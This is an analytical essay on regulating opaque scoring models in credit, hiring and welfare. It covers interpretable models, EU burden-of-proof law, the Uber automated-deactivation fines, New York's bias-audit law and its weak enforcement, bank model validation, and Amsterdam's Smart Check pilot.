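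The third interpretable model, XNNTab, never trailed by more than 0.064 and was slightly ahead on one dataset. But XNNTab is a neural network, and its developers' description of it as fully interpretable seems generous if the reader is a refused applicant rather than a specialist. A regulator who required "an interpretable model" without defining the term would probably receive many models of this kind.

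Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most credit and hiring decisions, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead, and no stable ranking emerged. The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. A regulator should therefore require the provider to try several types of model rather than prescribe one. This takes computing time, because the methods that look for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

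The researchers also had to choose a maximum size for a readable decision tree, and they chose six levels. A tree with six levels can have 64 different outcomes, so a regulator might want a lower limit for a model that applicants are supposed to understand.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but using a readable model reduced accuracy only to a limited extent. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. However, that study did not find interpretable models inherently more explainable, which is a reason to doubt that a points table would satisfy applicants by itself.

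### Images and free text

The case for readable models is weaker when the input is a photograph or a CV. A single pixel, unlike income, means nothing by itself, so a points table for pixels would be useless. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger gaps in accuracy for data with very many features or subtle patterns. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but worse when the outcome depends on many features acting together.

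The 2021 survey cites image models whose workings people can supposedly understand. Some of them display parts of training images that resemble the parts used to classify a new image. Most image models don't provide even this much explanation, but a neural network still determines which parts count as similar.

When a system assesses documents, a company can often split the task in two. The haulage company could have a language model extract a few facts from each CV, such as the applicant's licence and years of lorry driving, and then score those facts with a points table. An auditor could check each fact against the CV and each score against the table. The score would leave out anything else the language model had picked up from the CV, which might include signs of a good driver as well as the applicant's tone or college.

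### Readable and still unfair

An algorithm called CORELS produced a rule list from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps its workings secret. Its first rule treats young men and young women differently. Anyone reading the list can see this, but that doesn't settle whether a court should accept it.

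A less obvious problem with SmartLoan's table is that it gives up to 20 points for years with the current employer, so a mother who has just returned to work gets none. An auditor can find this penalty in a minute, without submitting a thousand pairs of applications. The auditor would still need data on actual applicants to establish how many women it affects, and the lender would still have a chance to justify it.

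Readable rules can also rest on bad data. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for building such rules, warns that they may reflect bias, faulty measurement or the sampling method. In a famous medical example, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their death rate. Doctors could recognise the mistake because they could read the rule. A lender's mistakes may be harder to spot, since few people have strong expectations about how six years in a job should compare with one missed payment.

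### Making the company prove it

A regulator can let a company choose its own model and make the company bear the risk of not understanding it. EU discrimination law has taken this approach for decades, and one of the leading cases concerned an opaque system run by people.

In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer gave workers pay supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Women earned 6.85% less than men on average, and workers could not tell how the employer had applied its criteria to them. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. She did not have to identify which criterion caused the difference.

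Later directives extended the same two steps to other kinds of discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the Court added that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a complete refusal to disclose information may count towards the presumption of discrimination. An employer whose vendor won't explain its hiring tool could therefore face that presumption as soon as someone produces selection rates with a large gap between groups.

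The burden of proof can decide a case by itself when the evidence is thin. The haulage company's tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the 95% interval for the impact ratio ran from 0.59 to 1.09. Because that interval includes values on both sides of 0.8, the authority cannot prove that the true ratio is below 0.8 and the company cannot prove that it is at least 0.8, so whichever of them has the burden of proof loses.

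Such a blanket rule would be harsh on small companies. Even if the tool had advanced 50 men and 50 women, the interval would run from 0.76 to 1.32, and the company would fail. It would need about 155 applicants of each sex to pass with equal results. Discrimination law is fairer because the burden of proof shifts to the company only after someone has produced evidence against it.

The AI Act will apply a version of this rule before anyone complains. A provider must demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, and if it persistently fails to supply basic items such as the technical file, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system. But most providers will assess themselves, and a complete file can describe a model that nobody understands. The rule would be stronger if providers had to submit test results measured against a public limit, such as the failure-rate certificates that Levy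 and Perl propose.

Courts can also impose financial penalties on companies that disobey orders to explain automated decisions. In 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 to two drivers because it had not obeyed an order to explain how it used automation in dismissing them, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports. Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day it did not comply.

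### Who pays for the harm

EU liability law does much more for people injured by an opaque system than for people turned down by one. The new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company ignores a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

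But the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan or discrimination as such. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that could have helped in those cases by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

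Marta would therefore have to rely on national law, equality law or the GDPR. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a company that has infringed the regulation escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. But Marta would first have to prove the infringement and show that it caused her loss. Causation is difficult to prove if she doesn't know whether a lawful procedure would have refused her too.

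### Rules that need no view of the model

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by enforcing a duty that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. The European Data Protection Board published the authority's summary in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

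The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. France's data protection authority, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020 and passed it to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

To establish this, the authority had to find out what happened between the software flagging a driver and the driver's deactivation, and whether the driver lost income as a result. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software looked for unnecessary detours, among other things. The authority did not need to know how the software recognised fraud, because the deactivations could have been unlawful even if every flagged driver had been cheating.

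Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. So even the simple question of whether a person took part is in dispute. Reliable logs of who reviewed each case, and when, should be able to settle it, while no one could promise nearly as much certainty about a neural network's reasoning.

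The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, but it came about six years after the complaint, by which time Uber had already stopped the practice. It may also be reduced. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. The article also notes that the Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 would have changed the legal analysis.

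A bigger weakness is that a company can comply by hiring people to click "approve", although lawyers writing for the National Law Review think routine approval is unlikely to be enough. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) says the appeal is likely to influence where courts draw the line between a system that flags a case and one that in effect decides it. If the courts accept a nominal review, compliance will be easy to check but will achieve very little.

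Courts can also reverse the decisions themselves. *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (Butler, 2021) reports that in 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers it had accused of fraud, because the decisions to dismiss them were based solely on automated processing. The drivers got their accounts back without having to disprove the fraud accusations. The ruling is a weak precedent because it was a default judgment, issued after Uber did not appear in court.

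### Banning the use

In 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the Dutch law authorising SyRI, a fraud detection system, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. SyRI combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It did not appeal the ruling, and it stopped using SyRI.

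The judges lacked the information to determine whether SyRI was accurate or discriminatory, but they didn't have to decide either question because they counted that lack against the government. But the problem was secrecy, which the government could have ended by publishing the model. The judgment gives less guidance on a company that discloses everything about a neural network and still can't explain it. The reasoning also suits public bodies best, because a citizen who dislikes the tax office's system can't choose another tax office.

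Legislatures can impose bans without waiting for a court. The AI Act has prohibited most emotion recognition at work since February 2025, and the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. An inspector enforcing the emotion recognition ban only has to establish that an employer uses such a system. But a ban also rules out systems that would have worked well, including ones nobody has built yet.

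### Useful systems and double standards

The most serious objection comes from medicine. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show they work. If a regulator bans an opaque system that finds more tumours than any readable one, people may die as a result.

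Lending is a poor fit for this argument. A hospital can usually follow up patients whom a system classified as healthy, but a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The black box may also be only slightly more accurate. Suppose SmartLoan's black box and its points table would each refuse 1,000 of the 10,000 people in its original test, including 300 defaulters for the black box and 290 for the table. Using the table would let through ten more defaulters, at a cost of €36,000, and refuse ten more good borrowers, at a cost of €4,000, which comes to €4 per applicant. Those ten good borrowers might object, but €4 seems a reasonable price for decisions that all 10,000 people can check.

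A regulator can find out how much accuracy would be lost by using an interpretable model before deciding whether to require one. Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she suggested making companies that introduce a black box report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The milder rule would require little of lenders beyond computing time. An auditor would have to check that they had seriously tried to build an accurate interpretable model, because a lender that wants to keep its black box has an incentive to build a bad one.

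The other common objection is that these rules demand more of machines than of loan officers, whose accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. This objection fails for the burden of proof, because the employer in *Danfoss* had to justify a system that people operated. One reason to be stricter with software is that a fault in a widely used scoring model can affect the same applicant at several lenders, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants she sees.

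The objection is much stronger against Article 22. If a manager at Uber had read the same ratings and closed the same accounts, the authority would have had no case under that article, even if the manager had made worse decisions than the software. Human reviewers often add errors, but they can also consider facts that the system never received, such as a road closure that forced a driver to make a detour. This helps the driver only if he can explain the detour before his account is closed and the reviewer has the power to keep it open.

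## What mandatory audits have produced

How useful an outside audit requirement is depends on the audits companies publish and the authority that reads them. New York City has the longest record, because in July 2023 it became the first government to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary on its website with the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer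 doesn't have to provide one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that never commissioned an audit could therefore owe up to about $547,500 a year.

The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular score in its audit. In one of the city's own examples of a proper audit, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer complies with the law once it publishes that figure. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that the city's guidance confirms the employer doesn't have to change the tool or stop using it. The employer could still be liable under ordinary discrimination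 law, which a different city agency enforces.

### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so nobody knows how many reports there should have been.

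The search took hundreds of hours because the researchers knew of no central collection of the reports. Some employers also posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results.

Many of the reports give little information about how a tool treats real applicants. In 16% of them, the auditor used test data instead of records of actual use. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to score every group alike whatever the real tool does. In another case, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

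Real records can mislead too, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten companies each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 of each, while the haulage company advances 50 men and 30 women, an impact ratio of 0.6. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women advance, so the ratio is 0.96. The haulage company may publish that figure as its own audit if it contributed its records to the pool. This could easily happen without any intent to hide a disparity, since a real employer may set a higher cut-off than the others. Gerchick and colleagues think that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably shared some underlying results.

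83% of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. The audits also showed signs of carelessness or confusion. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor declared a failure.

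The published ratios look better if one counts individual ratios than if one counts audits. In an earlier, smaller collection, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These figures are compatible, because if each ratio has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit that reports 20 independent ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one that does. Some of the low ratios may therefore be due to chance in small groups. An employer could reasonably say so, but the law doesn't require it to report a confidence interval.

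### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues (2024) assembled the earlier collection, reported in *Null Compliance*, by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers explain why nobody can know whether the other employers without audit reports, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law.

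Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the haulage company hired in New York, it would need an audit, because it rejects everyone who scores below 60. If it instead gave the score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 40% and experience 20%, the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion. The company would then not need an audit, even though it would be using the same software with the same penalty for career breaks.

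The employer makes this judgement itself, and an outsider can't see the weights. A missing report may mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit but would rather not publish it. Because of this uncertainty, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", researchers can count only the employers that comply.

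Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* described how, according to lawyers, employers could place their tools outside the law by citing human involvement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. The law changed those employers' behaviour without producing any audits, but their applicants may simply have faced recruiters whom nobody audits.

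This discretion also makes the published results unrepresentative. An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination claim that costs far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues suggest this may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

### Thirty-two companies and two different counts

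In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

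Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies posted the results. Detecting these faults did not require access to a model, and a trained reader with a checklist could have found many of them in the published documents.

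The choice of companies was a bigger limitation than the missed violations. The department took the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Reviewing those companies could reveal bad audits but not employers that had published none.

Complaints were supposed to supply the other cases. The city received two in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call routing would help only a little, because an applicant who never receives a notice doesn't know that a tool scored her and has no reason to call.

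The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The lack of evidence means very little given how the department had looked for it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better complaint handling, closer reviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without first receiving a complaint, or to investigate fully the 17 violations that the state had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors found that it had this power and rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a company that sells these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

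### What has changed since the state's audit

The department got a new commissioner in January 2026, under a new mayor. Its first announced priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). That suggests a more active agency, but hiring software was not among those first priorities.

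New legislation has barely focused on the text of the 2021 law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. In October the City Council discussed bills that would require outside validation of certain AI models, including for disparate impact, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, a person whose complaint led to a penalty could receive 25% of the money. That would give people a reason to complain, but the bills had not become law at the time of the report.

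State law may matter more. In December 2025 New York State added disparate impact to its Human Rights Law, so a rejected applicant can sue over a discriminatory effect without proving intent, though courts had mostly allowed such claims already. A published impact ratio of 0.6 is now clearly useful evidence for such an applicant, which gives employers even more reason to decide that their tools fall outside the audit law.

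Other states have copied the notices more readily than the audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about a tool, its purpose and its data, but doesn't require a bias audit. Courts there may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect, also without requiring an audit. Because the Illinois law applies to the effect itself, an employer can't comply by publishing results that show discrimination.

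### How banks validate their models

Banks have checked their own models under official supervision for much longer. In the United States, supervisors expect a bank to have its important models validated by people who did not build them, either employees in a separate department or outside consultants. These validators can usually see the code, data and development records, which is far more than a typical New York auditor receives.

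A validation normally proceeds as follows:

1. The bank lists its models, including those it buys from vendors, and ranks them by how much money depends on them and what decisions they support.
2. The validators examine whether the design makes sense for the purpose, whether the data are suitable, and whether the code does what the documents describe.
3. They compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and often with the predictions of a rival model.
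4. They report the faults, and can recommend that the bank reject the model or restrict its use until the developers fix them.
5. The bank monitors the model afterwards, and validates it again if it changes substantially or performs worse.

Suppose a model assigned a 10% risk of default to 1,000 borrowers, and 130 defaulted. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

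so 130 is more than three standard deviations above the expected 100. A result that high would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. Defaults are not independent in a recession, so the validators would also check whether borrowers in general had done badly that year before blaming the model.

On 17 April 2026, three American federal agencies issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and oversight of vendors but puts more emphasis on matching the effort to a model's importance, according to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports.

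Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other kinds of AI. If a bank replaced its scorecard with a language model, the guidance might therefore no longer cover the system. The OCC's November guidance for examiners fills part of that gap without creating new requirements. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors will criticise a bank only if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law, not merely for departing from the model guidance.

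Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, has taken a broader approach in Guideline E-23, which was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated financial institutions of all sizes, including insurers, though smaller institutions may do less. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

Even full access has not prevented serious failures. In January 2012 JPMorgan's validators approved a new model for estimating how much a portfolio of credit derivatives could lose, which cut the estimated risk by about half. The bank then lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio. Its inquiry found that the model had relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum. For a rise from 2% to 3%,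 it would have given 20% (1/5) instead of 40% (1/2.5).

A competent validator could have found that error by recalculating a few rows. The inquiry found some evidence that the traders' department had pressed the validators to hurry, and that they may have overlooked flaws as a result. The validators had also asked the model's developers for fixes, but approved the model before the fixes were finished.

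A Wells Fargo case is closer to the position of a refused borrower. In 2018 the bank disclosed that a mistake in its software for assessing changes to mortgages had overstated lawyers' fees. As a result, the bank had wrongly refused or failed to offer help to about 870 customers, about 545 of whom lost their homes. The mistake began in 2010 and lasted for years, even though the bank's staff could read every line of the calculation.

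Supervisors want validation mainly to protect the bank from losses, and a bank loses little when it refuses someone who would have repaid. This focus may be narrowing. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two of the agencies told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Separate fair-lending laws protect applicants, but a good validation report is not evidence that a bank obeys them. Outsiders also can't easily judge how often validation works, because supervisors keep their examination findings confidential, whereas New York's audits are public, which is partly why they look worse.

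### Amsterdam's welfare model

Public bodies can be more open. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and later let journalists examine it. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published the results in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city shared internal documents and versions of the model. It could not hand over people's welfare records, so it ran the journalists' tests on the real data and gave them the totals.

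Smart Check was a readable model, an explainable boosting machine. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and postcode. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

When the city tested the first version on past cases, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often than others. The developers gave some training records more weight to correct this, and the gap by nationality largely disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 new applications, and this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did without being better at finding those that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000.

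A pilot of that size can't establish small differences, so part of the reversal may have been chance. But the case against the model didn't depend on the exact gap, because the model had performed no better than the caseworkers. The model was readable and the correction had worked on old records, but that had not been enough to predict how the model would treat new applicants.

Amsterdam also tied its decision to the test, which New York's law does not do. Officials had said they would continue only if the model was fair and useful, and they had the power to stop. Cancelling a pilot is much easier than withdrawing a product that earns money. No law had required the pilot, so another city could have trusted the results on past cases and put the model straight into use.

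### Who pays the auditor

In New York the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop, use or distribute the tool, and those who work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But the last two restrictions apply only "during the bias audit", so an auditor could hope for a consulting contract afterwards. The rules require impartial judgement but no licence, examination or experience.

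Three of the 11 auditors that Gerchick and colleagues identified produced 56% of the reports. An auditor with few clients has a strong reason to keep each of them, although a small market doesn't prove that the work is bad. An employer that dislikes one auditor's draft can also try another.

The best evidence on whether auditors' independence matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly gave some factories a different system. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.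 Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from that of repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than bias, unless the second auditor gets the same records as the first.

California's 2026 auditor-registry law is a more modest remedy. Under a 2025 version of the bill, AB 1405, anyone carrying out an AI audit required by state law would first have to enrol with a state agency, where the public could report an auditor's misconduct. This would let a regulator find every auditor and notice repeated complaints about any one. But enrolment doesn't test whether an auditor is competent, as accreditation does. American accounting firms that audit listed companies must also register, but a public board inspects samples of their work too. Without such inspections, a registry of AI auditors would probably not have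 caught the auditor that used random numbers.

### Which failures better methods could fix

The failures in these cases have different causes, and only some of them are about how to test a model:

| Kind of failure | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A spreadsheet divides by the wrong number; an auditor tests random scores | Recalculation, and tests at the cut-off the employer really uses |
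| Scope | An employer gives the score 40% of the weight and needs no audit | A law that covers any tool whose score reaches the decision-maker |
| Access | A reader can't separate one employer's results from pooled data | A right to each employer's own records |
| Incentive | The company picks the auditor and can hide a bad result | Random assignment, and reports that go directly to the authority |
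| Enforcement | The city finds one problem where the state finds 17 | Trained reviewers, and registration before a tool goes into use |

Suppose, to invent some figures, that 30% of biased hiring tools fall under the law, 50% of those get an audit with usable data, 70% of such audits reveal the bias, 50% of the bad results are published, and the authority acts on 10% of those. The share of biased tools that it acts on is then

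0.30 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.10 ≈ 0.5%

A perfect testing method would raise this to 0.75%. Bringing every tool under the law would raise it to 1.75%, and acting on every published result to 5.25%.

However, these steps affect one another. If New York penalised employers for bad ratios without changing its definition, more employers would give the score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion, and the city might have fewer audits than it does now.
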